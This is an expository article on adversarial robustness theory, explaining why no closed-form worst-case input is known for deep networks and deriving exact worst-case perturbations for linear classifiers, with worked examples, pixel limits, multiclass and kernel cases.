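# Worst-case inputs in adversarial robustness theory: why deep networks have no formula for them and what linear models can show instead

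## What is a worst-case input, and what would a formula for it give?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input slightly to cause a mistake. The theory centers on the worst-case input, which is the input, among all those close to a given one, on which the model does worst. A short formula gives this input exactly for the simplest models, which separate two categories with a weighted sum, but nobody knows a general formula for deep neural networks, the models behind modern image recognition. Theorists therefore often analyze robust training in simple models, and it takes separate evidence to show that their conclusions also hold for deep networks.

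A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input x, which is a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. It computes a score for every possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. When there are only two labels, called binary labels, researchers write them as +1 and −1. The classifier then needs only one score, f(x), whose sign gives the predicted label. If y is the correct label, the product y·f(x), called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

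A linear model computes its score as f(x) = w·x + b, multiplying each input number by a fixed weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. A deep network stacks many such sums in layers, with a simple nonlinear step between layers. In a ReLU network that step is max(0, z), so a hidden unit outputs its sum z when z is positive and zero otherwise. This step makes the score a function made of many flat pieces that meet at creases; without it, the layers would collapse into a single linear model. θ stands for all the weights of a model.

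The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on one example. For binary labels, a common choice is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), which is about 0.05 when the margin y·f(x) is 3 and about 3.05 when it is −3. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each number that the loss depends on. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to raise the loss.

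Mądry and Kolter's tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, show a classifier that labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. When they add a pattern of noise multiplied by 0.005, too faint for a person to see, the classifier labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence. The pattern looks random but is carefully chosen, and the choice of pattern matters far more than the amount of noise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Carefully chosen changes about one sixteenth as large made it get every digit wrong.

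To make "close" precise, researchers fix a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change δ, and a limit ε. The perturbation ball is the set of all δ whose norm is at most ε. Three norms are in common use:

- ℓ∞, the largest change to any single number in the input
- ℓ2, the ordinary Euclidean length of the change
- ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes.

With ℓ∞ and ε = 8/255, a usual setting for small photographs, the attacker may change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The ball is a convention about what the attacker may do. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that it makes the attacker's power explicit and reproducible but is not a complete theory of which images look alike to people. For example, a slightly rotated copy of a picture can fall far outside the ball.

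A worst-case input is x + δ*, where δ* maximizes L(θ, x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ in the ball. There can be more than one. An adversarial example is any input in the ball that the classifier gets wrong, so it need not maximize the loss. The classifier may get even a worst-case input right. With binary labels and the loss above, it then gets every input in the ball right, because the loss goes up exactly when the margin goes down.

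Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball. For deep networks, published robust accuracy is usually measured by running a particular attack and counting the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This figure can be too high but never too low, since a better attack might cause more errors.

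### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the data small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average loss at the worst-case inputs small:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over examples (x, y), and the expression after "min over θ of" is the robust loss. The outer problem is to choose the weights. The inner problem, or inner maximisation, is to find the most damaging perturbation of each example with the weights fixed.

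Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, describe adversarial training as a loop. Each round draws a batch of examples, finds the perturbation of each one that maximises the loss under the current weights, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, using the gradient at the perturbed examples. Each adjustment changes the model, so the previous perturbations are out of date and the search has to start again. If the search takes k gradient steps, each training step needs about k times as much computation. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) identifies this as the main computational burden of adversarial training.

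Claims about a trained model's robustness also depend on the inner problem, because calling a classifier robust at x is a claim about the maximum over the ball. A failed attack does not establish robustness, since the search may have missed a perturbation that works. A certified bound can establish it by proving that no perturbation in the ball does more than a stated amount of damage, and the proof does not have to locate the worst-case input. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that such bounds are often conservative and may fail to certify a model that is in fact robust.

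### How the problem took its present form

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning, and some of the first were on linear models. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and others noted that spammers could defeat linear spam filters by adding "good words" to their messages. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep networks in 2013. They looked for the smallest change to an input that would produce a chosen wrong label. They called the exact computation a hard problem and used an approximation, which found a hard-to-see change for every network and every sample they studied. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the cause was how close to linear these networks are. They treated the loss as linear around the input x and derived a one-step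 attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is exact for a linear model with binary labels and approximate for a deep network.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the min-max problem central to the subject. They borrowed it from robust optimisation, a field they trace to the statistician Abraham Wald, and approximated the inner maximum with many small gradient steps, a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, their network reached 87.3% standard accuracy and 45.8% under their strongest attack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists higher figures, 93.6% and 75.28%, for the most robust CIFAR-10 model in a catalogue of 186 robust models, at the same ε of 8/255. The newer robust figure comes from a different test, a battery of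 four attacks, so the comparison is rough. Both robust figures come from attacks, so neither gives the exact robust accuracy.

### What a closed form would give

A closed form is an explicit formula that takes the weights, the example and ε, and returns the worst-case perturbation without a search. Some results come near to this and still fall short. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) derives the following condition for the ℓ2 ball, in which g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

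δ* = ε · g(x + δ*) / ‖g(x + δ*)‖₂

The unknown δ* appears on both sides, so one has to guess a value, compute the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. The derivation also assumes that the loss curves upwards everywhere in the ball, and it guarantees that the iteration converges only when ε is small compared with the ratio of the loss's slope to its curvature. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a closed form for a different problem, finding the best probability distribution over perturbations, but the formula contains two quantities that come from a further optimisation.

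The most obvious benefit of a true closed form would be exact evaluation. One calculation per example would give the worst loss in the ball. For binary labels, counting the examples still classified correctly at their worst loss would then give the robust accuracy on a test set, and no stronger attack could lower it.

A formula for the worst-case input would also give the correct gradient for training. By Danskin's theorem, if exactly one perturbation δ* is worst and certain smoothness conditions hold, the gradient of the robust loss with respect to the weights is the ordinary gradient at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed. That is why the training loop above can treat perturbed examples as ordinary data. But the theorem needs the actual maximiser, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that it does not strictly apply when PGD supplies an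 approximate one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case where a wrong solution to the inner maximisation produces a gradient of zero, which stalls training.

Even an exact worst-case input can give a bad training step if several inputs tie for worst. Suppose a model has two weights, and perturbations A and B are equally bad. The loss has gradient (2, 1) under A and (−2, 1) under B. A small step of −η·(2, 1) lowers the loss under A by 5η but raises the loss under B by 3η. The robust loss is the larger of the two, so it rises by 3η, although reducing the second weight alone would have lowered both. Mądry and colleagues had concluded from Danskin's theorem that a small step against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers the robust loss, unless that gradient is zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023)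 gives a counterexample and a corrected method. However, ordinary PGD training did better than the corrected method on ReLU networks with batch normalisation (a common rescaling step between layers), and Latorre et al. report that current theory cannot explain why. A formula for the largest loss in the ball would avoid the problem with ties by giving the robust loss as an explicit function of the weights, whose slopes and creases one could examine directly.

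Finally, a closed form helps with theory, because proving what adversarial training converges to requires knowing what the attacker does at every step. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, use the fact that the min-max problem becomes convex for linear models, so it has no false minima where training could get stuck. Convexity does not guarantee that every training procedure converges. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied a linear classifier and an attacker who take turns, each giving the best reply to the other's last move. They proved that the sequence may never settle, even though the game has a single equilibrium and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal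 Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) extends this kind of work to a newer architecture, with a theorem on the standard accuracy lost to adversarial training in a simplified, linear version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models.

### No formula, no fast algorithm, no solvable case

People often confuse three claims about the inner problem: that no formula for the worst-case input is known, that no fast algorithm for finding it exists, and that nobody can find it in any particular case.

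No general formula is known for deep networks, but this alone shows little about the difficulty of the problem. Equations of the fifth degree have no general solution in terms of roots, yet a computer can find their solutions to many decimal places almost instantly. A formula can also exist and be useless. A ReLU network with n hidden units has at most 2ⁿ patterns of units switched on and off, and one could write the worst-case loss as the largest value over all those patterns. Evaluating that expression for a network of realistic size would require an enormous search. There is no known formula for deep networks that can be evaluated without such a search.

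The claim that no fast algorithm exists covers every network of a given kind, and it needs a proof. For ReLU networks, the problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and no formula that is quick to evaluate can work for all of them. Some algorithms could still be fast on many of the networks people actually train. Authors often give a weaker reason for pessimism, that the loss is non-concave in the input. Its surface may have many separate peaks, so simple hill-climbing is not guaranteed to find the highest one. But non-concavity alone does not make a problem hard, since many non-concave problems are easy to solve.

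The worst-case input can be found exactly in some cases. Gu (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness*, lists combinatorial optimisation among the ways to verify a network. This method works through the on-off patterns systematically, and for small networks it can find the exact answer. A linear model with binary labels needs no search. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* replaces the inner search during training with the closed-form worst case of a linearised network, which only approximates the worst case for the network being trained.

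## How is the worst-case input of a linear binary classifier found exactly?

For a linear model with two labels, the inner maximisation takes a few lines of arithmetic. The running example is a classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and constant b = 0, applied to the input x = (1, 1, 0), whose correct label is y = +1. Its score is 2·1 − 1·1 + 0.5·0 = 1, so the margin is also 1. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), is 0.313.

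### From the highest loss to the lowest margin

The logistic loss falls as the margin rises, so the perturbation with the highest loss is the one with the lowest margin. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) shows this by moving the maximisation inside the logarithm and exponential, which are both increasing functions, until only a linear function is left to maximise. The same perturbation is also worst for any other loss that never rises with the margin, because the argument uses no other property of the logistic loss. One example is the hinge loss max(0, 1 − margin) used in support vector machines.

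The margin of the perturbed input splits into two parts:

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ)

The attacker cannot change the first part. The second is a weighted sum of the changes, and the attacker wants it as negative as possible. How negative it can get depends on the ball. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, is the largest value that w·δ can take when the norm of δ is at most 1. Scaling the ball by ε scales this value too, so the largest value within the perturbation ball is ε‖w‖\*. Whenever the ball contains δ it also contains −δ, so the most negative value is −ε‖w‖\*, and this holds for either label. The smallest margin anywhere in the ball, the robust margin, is therefore

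y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖\*

The classifier is right everywhere in the ball exactly when this number is positive.

### The worst perturbation under each norm

In an ℓ∞ ball, the attacker may change each input number by up to ε, independently of the others. When y = +1, the attacker lowers each number with a positive weight by ε and raises each number with a negative weight by ε. Changing the i-th number this way reduces the margin by ε|wᵢ|. The total drop is therefore ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, which is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example this norm is 3.5, so with ε = 0.2 the margin drops by 0.7.

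An ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of δ to ε. w·δ is most negative when δ has the full length ε and points in the opposite direction to w, so the changes are proportional to the weights. The score then drops by ε‖w‖₂, and here ‖w‖₂ = √5.25, or about 2.29.

An ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes to the input numbers. Changing input number i by one unit moves the score by |wᵢ|, so the attacker puts the entire change into the number with the largest |wᵢ|. The dual norm is the ℓ∞ norm, which is 2 for the weights in the example.

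| Ball | Dual norm of w | Worst δ | Example, ε = 0.2 | Robust margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | −εy·sign(w) | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | 0.300 | 0.554 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | −εy·w/‖w‖₂ | (−0.175, 0.087, −0.044) | 0.542 | 0.458 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | −εy·sign(wⱼ) on input number j, where \|wⱼ\| is largest | (−0.2, 0, 0) | 0.600 | 0.437 |

Direct substitution confirms the first row. The perturbed input is (0.8, 1.2, −0.2), and its score is 1.6 − 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.3.

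Chan (2020), in *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, proves the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 answers by using an inequality to bound the damage any perturbation in the ball can do, then giving a perturbation that reaches the bound. For ℓ∞, the bound comes from Hölder's inequality, w·δ ≥ −‖δ‖∞‖w‖₁. The proof needs no derivatives, which is useful because the ℓ∞ norm is not differentiable everywhere. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) gives one formula for every norm, δ\* = −εy·v/‖v‖, where v is a subgradient (a generalized slope) of the dual norm at w. Where the dual norm is not differentiable, it has many subgradients, and each gives an equally damaging perturbation. For example, if two weights tie for the largest absolute value, an ℓ1 attacker can do the same damage by changing either of the corresponding inputs or by splitting the change between them.

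The input x does not appear in any of these answers, so each gives one fixed pattern that is the worst perturbation for every input labelled +1, and the negative of that pattern is the worst for every input labelled −1.

FGSM is exact here because the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the input is −y·s·w, where s = 1/(1 + exp(margin)) is always positive. The gradient therefore has the same signs as −y·w, and a step of size ε along those signs lands on the worst-case input derived above. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, also find that FGSM gives the worst-case input for linear regression and logistic regression (a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss). Ribeiro and colleagues point out that PGD's extra steps bring no gain on a linear model, because a single step already solves the inner problem.

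### The smallest change that flips the label

The same formula answers a second question: how large must ε be before the attacker can change the predicted label? The robust margin of a correctly classified input reaches zero when ε equals

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*

In the example, an attack can flip the label when ε exceeds 1/3.5 = 0.286 for ℓ∞, 1/2.29 = 0.436 for ℓ2 or 1/2 = 0.5 for ℓ1. *Min-Distance Attacks* (Chan, 2020) describes the attack as moving x to the nearest point of the boundary, where the score is zero. That point is (0.714, 1.286, −0.286) for ℓ∞, (0.619, 1.190, −0.095) for ℓ2 and (0.5, 1, 0) for ℓ1. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) restates a 1997 lemma by Melachrinoudis that covers all ℓp norms with p at least 1. The dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

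The three distances measure size differently, so the flip with the smallest distance is not the smallest change by every measure. The ℓ∞ flip changes each of the three input numbers by 0.286, which gives it a Euclidean length of 0.495, longer than the ℓ2 flip.

Since the flipping distance does not depend on ε, calculating it once per test example is enough to find the robust accuracy at every ε. Robust accuracy is the share of examples that the model classifies correctly and whose flipping distance is greater than ε. Multiplying w and b by 10 leaves the flipping distance unchanged but changes the robust loss. At ε = 0.2 in the ℓ∞ ball, this rescaling raises the robust margin from 0.3 to 3 and cuts the loss from 0.554 to 0.049, yet the classifier still gives every input the same label. A lower robust loss therefore does not always mean greater robustness.

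Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a related guarantee for any classifier whose scores have continuous derivatives. With two labels, it divides the margin by the largest dual norm of the score's gradient in a region around x. No perturbation that is smaller than the result and stays inside the region can change the label. A linear score has the same gradient w everywhere, so the result equals the true flipping distance. For a nonlinear score, it may fall short of the true distance because the steepest gradient in the region may not lie on the attacker's path.

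### The robust loss as a function of the weights

Substituting the robust margin into the logistic loss gives the robust loss on one example:

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖\*))

The inner maximisation is gone, so adversarial training becomes an ordinary minimisation over w and b. Goodfellow and colleagues published an early version of this objective for the ℓ∞ ball, but their formula also multiplies the term ε‖w‖₁ by the label y. This is correct only for y = +1, because for y = −1 the formula would make the attack lower the loss.

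Regression needs a small change to the argument. The label y is now any number, the model predicts w·x, and the loss is the squared error (y − w·x)². The attacker gains by pushing the prediction further from y in whichever direction it is already off. The prediction can move by at most ε‖w‖\* either way, so the worst squared error is

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖\*)²

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) bases its analysis on this formula. The weights and input of the example give a prediction of 1. If the true value is 1.5, the squared error is 0.25, and an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.2 can lower the prediction to 0.3 and raise the error to 1.2² = 1.44. If the true value is 1, shifting the prediction by 0.7 in either direction gives an error of 0.7² = 0.49.

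Both robust losses are convex in the weights. For the logistic loss, the expression inside the exponential is a linear function of w and b plus a norm, and both are convex. The function log(1 + exp(z)) is convex and increasing in z, and applying such a function to a convex expression gives a convex result. For regression, |y − w·x| + ε‖w‖\* is convex and never negative, and squaring is convex and increasing on nonnegative numbers. Convexity also follows without these formulas, because the ordinary loss of a linear model is convex in the weights for any fixed perturbation, and the maximum of convex functions is convex.

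The inner problem is easy because the loss depends on δ only through the single number w·δ, and the dual norm gives the exact range of that number. Convexity in the weights does not make it easy, since a loss with that property can still have separate peaks in δ, as the tie in regression shows.

With an ℓ∞ attacker, the formula's ε‖w‖₁ term is not differentiable wherever a weight is zero, which slows down gradient methods. Ribeiro and colleagues replace the term with an extra variable that must be at least as large. The loss rises with that variable, so minimisation pushes it down to the term's true value and the answer does not change. The new objective is smooth, and the guaranteed error after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/k instead of 1/√k. For regression, they reformulate the problem differently and repeatedly solve a weighted least-squares problem. On a dataset with the genomes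 of 504 lines of wheat, this method converged in under five minutes, while a general-purpose convex solver had not finished after a day.

The closed-form losses are still used inside larger systems. In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) apply the robust hinge and logistic losses to the last layer of a deep network, which is linear. Their attacker perturbs the numbers that enter this layer, not the image, so the result is not the network's worst-case input. With more than two classes, their formula gives only an upper bound.

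### Limits on pixel values

The ball can include inputs that are not valid images, such as the worst-case ℓ∞ input in the example, (0.8, 1.2, −0.2), when pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. The worst valid input can still be found exactly, because the pixel limits and ε each restrict a pixel to an interval. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* combines the two into a single interval for each pixel. The attacker then moves each pixel as far as its interval allows in the direction that lowers the margin, which gives the same result as computing the unrestricted answer and clipping it to between 0 and 1. In the example, the second pixel is already at 1 and cannot rise, and the third is already at 0 and cannot fall. Only the first can move, so the worst perturbation is (−0.2, 0, 0) and the robust margin is 0.6 instead of 0.3. With the pixel limits, the worst perturbation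 depends on x as well as on the label.

For ℓ2, clipping the unrestricted perturbation may not give the worst case, because it can leave the perturbation shorter than ε. In the example, clipping changes (−0.175, 0.087, −0.044) to (−0.175, 0, 0), but the best choice is (−0.2, 0, 0). In general, the attacker makes the changes proportional to the weights, stops each one at its limit, and scales up the rest until the total length is ε. The attacker only has to search for the scale, which is a single number.

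Under ℓ1, the attacker still starts with the input number whose weight is largest but moves on to the next largest when the first reaches its limit. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, prove that this order is optimal. If the input were (0.6, 0.5, 0) and ε were 0.8, the attacker would lower the first number by 0.6, to zero, and raise the second by the remaining 0.2. The limits matter a lot for this norm because a usual ε for small colour photographs is 12, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1. Croce and Hein calculate that, for random images, the best perturbation changes more than 2ε numbers on average, or more than 24 at this ε, whereas without the limits it would change just one.

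Pixel limits also affect the flipping distance. In the example, only the first number can usefully move, and it has to fall by 0.5, so the distance becomes 0.5 under all three norms. Hein and Andriushchenko showed how to find the smallest flipping change under pixel limits in about the time it takes to sort the input numbers. Such a change does not always exist. If b were 2 in the example, the lowest score of any allowed input would be 1, at (0, 1, 0), so no allowed change could flip the label. In such cases, the method in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) returns the corner of the allowed region closest to the boundary.

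### How many tiny changes add up

With only three input numbers, an ℓ∞ attacker needs changes of 0.286 to flip the label. Images have thousands of numbers, and the drop in the margin, ε‖w‖₁, has a term for each of them. Goodfellow and colleagues note that with n inputs and weights of average size m, the drop is εmn, so it grows in proportion to n even though no single change exceeds ε. They call this a kind of "accidental steganography", in which the model responds to a faint signal that matches its weights even when much stronger signals are present.

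A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers. At ε = 8/255, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by about 96m. If the attacker instead chose the direction of each change at random, most contributions would cancel. With weights of equal size, the score would typically move by about 1.7m, less than a fiftieth as much. This fits the earlier finding that carefully chosen changes do far more harm than random noise.

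If all n weights have the same size m and ε is fixed, the drop grows with the square root of n under the ℓ2 norm and stays constant under the ℓ1 norm. Croce and Hein list 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1 as the usual values of ε for CIFAR-10, which give drops of about 28m and 12m.

The margin can grow with the number of inputs, so high dimension alone does not make a classifier fragile. Suppose each of n inputs is 0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other, and every weight is 1. The margin is then 0.1n, the drop is εn, and the flipping distance is 0.1 for any n. A classifier becomes fragile when many inputs add to ‖w‖₁ but add little to the margin. Suppose instead that one informative input has value 1 and weight 1, and n uninformative inputs are zero in this image but have weights of 0.01. The flipping distance is then 1/(1 + 0.01n), which is 1 with no uninformative inputs but about 0.032 with 3,000,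 close to 8/255. Adversarial training changes the weights a linear model learns, and so also changes the ratio of the margin to ‖w‖₁.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the exact attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. They trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate on unaltered images was 1.6%. They then moved each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the sign of its weight and the image's label. This raised the error rate to 99%. Because the attack is exact, the model's robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 is 1%. The pattern of signs has no connection that a person would recognise with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

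A change of 0.25 is large compared with the 8/255 (about 0.03) usual for colour photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits. However, their formula does not include the limits on pixel values. Much of an MNIST image is blank background, where pixels are already at zero and cannot go lower, so the error for valid images could be below 99%.

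## At what point does the exact calculation break down?

The calculation for linear binary classifiers works because the loss depends on the perturbation δ only through one number, the margin, and the margin is linear in δ. With more than two classes, the loss depends on several numbers. If the score is nonlinear, the dual norm no longer gives the range of the margin. Some models that lack one of these properties still have an exact answer, but most deep networks lack both.

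### Several classes with linear scores

Suppose a linear classifier computes one score per class, fₖ(x) = wₖ·x + bₖ, and let f₀ be the score of the correct class. The margin over a single rival k is f₀ − fₖ. This is a linear function with weights w₀ − wₖ, so its lowest value in the ball is

f₀(x) − fₖ(x) − ε‖w₀ − wₖ‖\*

The classifier is right everywhere in the ball exactly when this number is positive for every rival class. With ten classes, computing the exact robust accuracy on a test set takes nine such calculations per image.

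We find the size of the smallest change that flips the label in the same way, by dividing each margin by ‖w₀ − wₖ‖\* and keeping the smallest result. Taking the minimum over rivals gives the right answer even when the nearest tie between the correct class and rival k lies where a third class already outscores both. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, prove this for any continuous classifier. On the straight path from x to that tie, the third class must overtake the correct one at a point closer to x, and the minimum already includes that closer tie.

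The loss is harder to handle than the label. The usual loss for several classes is the cross-entropy,

log(1 + Σₖ exp(fₖ(x + δ) − f₀(x + δ)))

where the sum runs over the rivals. With one rival this is the logistic loss. With several, the perturbation that most helps one rival may hurt another. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a single perturbation usually cannot line up with the weights of every class.

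With more than two classes, the worst-case input can be classified correctly even when the ball contains an adversarial example, which cannot happen with binary labels. In one example, the input is a single number, ε = 1, and there are four classes. The correct class always scores 0, rival A scores −1 + 1.1δ, and rivals B and C both score −1 − 0.9δ. At δ = 1, A scores 0.1, so the classifier is wrong, and the loss is 0.877. At δ = −1, B and C each score −0.1, so the classifier is right, but having two close rivals raises the loss to 1.076. Anyone who measured robust accuracy by checking only the highest-loss inputs would count this example as robust. Choosing δ separately to maximize each rival's score gives a loss of 1.365, which is a valid upper bound, but no single δ reaches it.

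The cross-entropy of a linear classifier is a convex function of δ, and a convex function on a ball reaches its maximum at an extreme point, one that does not lie between two other points of the ball. How far this narrows the search depends on the norm. An ℓ1 ball in n dimensions has only 2n extreme points, each of which changes a single input number by ε, up or down. For a CIFAR-10 photograph that makes 6,144 candidates, few enough to check all of them. In an ℓ2 ball, every point on the surface is extreme. An ℓ∞ ball has 2ⁿ corners, though most of them cannot be worst, because the loss depends only on the score differences. At most 2n corners need checking with three classes, but with ten classes and 3,072 input numbers the limit rises to about 4 × 10²³, and there is no general formula for finding the worst corner.

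FGSM is therefore no longer exact for linear scores, but a successful attack still proves that the classifier can be fooled on that input. When Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.25 on a linear classifier for all ten MNIST digits, the error rate was 99.9%. The classifier's robust accuracy for perturbations up to that size is therefore at most 0.1%, whatever the true worst-case inputs are.

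### Nonlinear models that still have an exact answer

A deep linear network has no nonlinear step between its layers, so with two labels it reduces to a single linear score, w·x + b, and the dual-norm formula gives the worst case. However, the robust training loss is convex in w but not in the weights of the separate layers. For example, if the score is u·v·x, the weights (u, v) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same classifier, but their midpoint, (0, 0), scores every input zero.

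A monotone network is one whose score never falls when an input number rises. Networks of ReLU units with no negative weights have this property, which suits problems such as credit scoring, where a higher income should not count against an applicant. In an ℓ∞ ball, the worst case for an input labelled +1 is the corner where every number is lower by ε, and for −1 it is the corner where every number is higher by ε. This holds even if the margin is nonlinear, because the corner gives every input number its least favourable value at once. ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls contain no such point, so monotonicity alone does not identify the worst case in them. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, lists monotone networks among the cases for which a hardness result for ReLU networks does not rule out fast algorithms.

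When the score is quadratic, finding the worst-case input in an ℓ2 ball takes a search over a single number. In *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer whose units output 0.09z² + 0.5z + 0.47, a parabola fitted to the ReLU. The score of such a network is a quadratic function of the input and may curve downwards in some directions, so following the slope can lead to an input that isn't the worst case.

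Suppose that ε = 1 and the margin is 1 + 0.4δ₁ + 0.2δ₂ − δ₂². At the lowest point on the surface of the ball, the gradient of the margin must equal −λδ for some number λ, since otherwise the attacker could slide along the surface and do better. Solving for δ gives

δ₁ = −0.4/λ and δ₂ = −0.2/(λ − 2)

At the true minimum, λ must also be at least 2, enough to cancel the downward curve of the margin. As λ rises from 2, the length of δ falls steadily from infinity towards zero, so exactly one value gives length 1. That value is about 2.203, which gives δ = (−0.182, −0.983) and a margin of −0.236. A single step of length 1 against the gradient at x would give a margin of 0.353 and miss the error. The search for λ needs an extra step when the gradient at x has no component along the direction of steepest downward curve, but the answer is still exact.

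Kuelbs and colleagues build this calculation into training. A theorem called the S-procedure turns the statement "the margin is at least t everywhere in the ball" into a condition on a matrix, with one extra number for each training example. Training then becomes a convex problem. Kuelbs and colleagues prove that this problem has the same optimum as the original min-max problem if the network has enough hidden units. On a small breast-cancer dataset, their network kept 76% accuracy under an FGSM attack of size 0.9, compared with 15% for a network trained without an attacker. FGSM is an ℓ∞ attack and does not always find the worst-case input here, so neither figure is a true robust accuracy. The search over λ does not work for ℓ∞ balls, where minimising a quadratic function is NP-hard in general.

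### Perturbing the features instead of the input

A kernel model is linear in a transformed input φ(x), a list of features that may be infinitely long. The user never computes φ, only the kernel k(x, x′), which is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′). The score is nonlinear in x, so an attacker who perturbs x faces a problem with no general formula. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker perturb φ(x) instead, by any vector of length at most r. The score is linear in that vector, so for squared error the worst loss has a closed form:

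(|y − f(x)| + r‖f‖)²

Here ‖f‖ is the length of the model's weight vector in feature space. The formula is the same as for linear regression under ℓ2, with features in place of inputs. It is convex in f, and Ribeiro and colleagues minimise it by solving a series of weighted kernel ridge regressions, a standard method for fitting kernel models.

The feature-space problem is a relaxation of the input-space problem whenever every allowed change to x moves φ(x) by at most r. The attacker then has all the options of someone who perturbs the input, and usually many more, so the formula gives an upper bound on the true worst loss. For the linear kernel, φ(x) = x and the two problems are the same. For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), a perturbation δ moves φ(x) by a squared distance of 2 − 2·exp(−γ‖δ‖₂²). The bound therefore covers an ℓ2 ball of radius ε if

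r² ≥ 2 − 2·exp(−γε²)

The paper's table of radii gives r where this condition needs r², because the derivation mixes distance with squared distance. For r below 1, the table overstates the size of the input perturbations the bound covers.

The bound can be loose, because most vectors near φ(x) are not the features of any input. Let γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, which requires r = 0.665. Suppose the model is a single bump centred on x, f(x′) = k(x, x′), and the true value is 1, so the error at x is zero. Within the input ball, the prediction falls no lower than 0.779, for a squared error of 0.049. The feature-space formula gives 0.442, about nine times as much. A small value of the formula therefore guarantees robustness to input perturbations, but the model may be robust even when the value is large.

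### A ReLU network with one input

None of these cases covers an ordinary ReLU network, and even a tiny one can defeat the linear formula. Take a single input number, ε = 1, and the margin

m(δ) = 1 + 0.5δ − 3·ReLU(δ − 0.4)

At δ = 0 the hidden unit is off and the slope is 0.5, so an attacker lowers the margin by moving left. FGSM goes straight to δ = −1, and PGD started at zero reaches the same point in smaller steps. The margin there is 0.5, so the classifier appears safe.

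The true worst case is at the other end, δ = 1. As δ increases from 0, the margin first rises to 1.2 at δ = 0.4. Then the hidden unit switches on, the slope becomes −2.5, and the margin falls to −0.3 at δ = 1. Every δ above 0.88 causes a misclassification. The gradient at zero does not reflect this drop, because a unit that is off contributes nothing to it. The linear formula for the flipping distance, margin divided by slope, gives 1/0.5 = 2, more than twice the true distance of 0.88.

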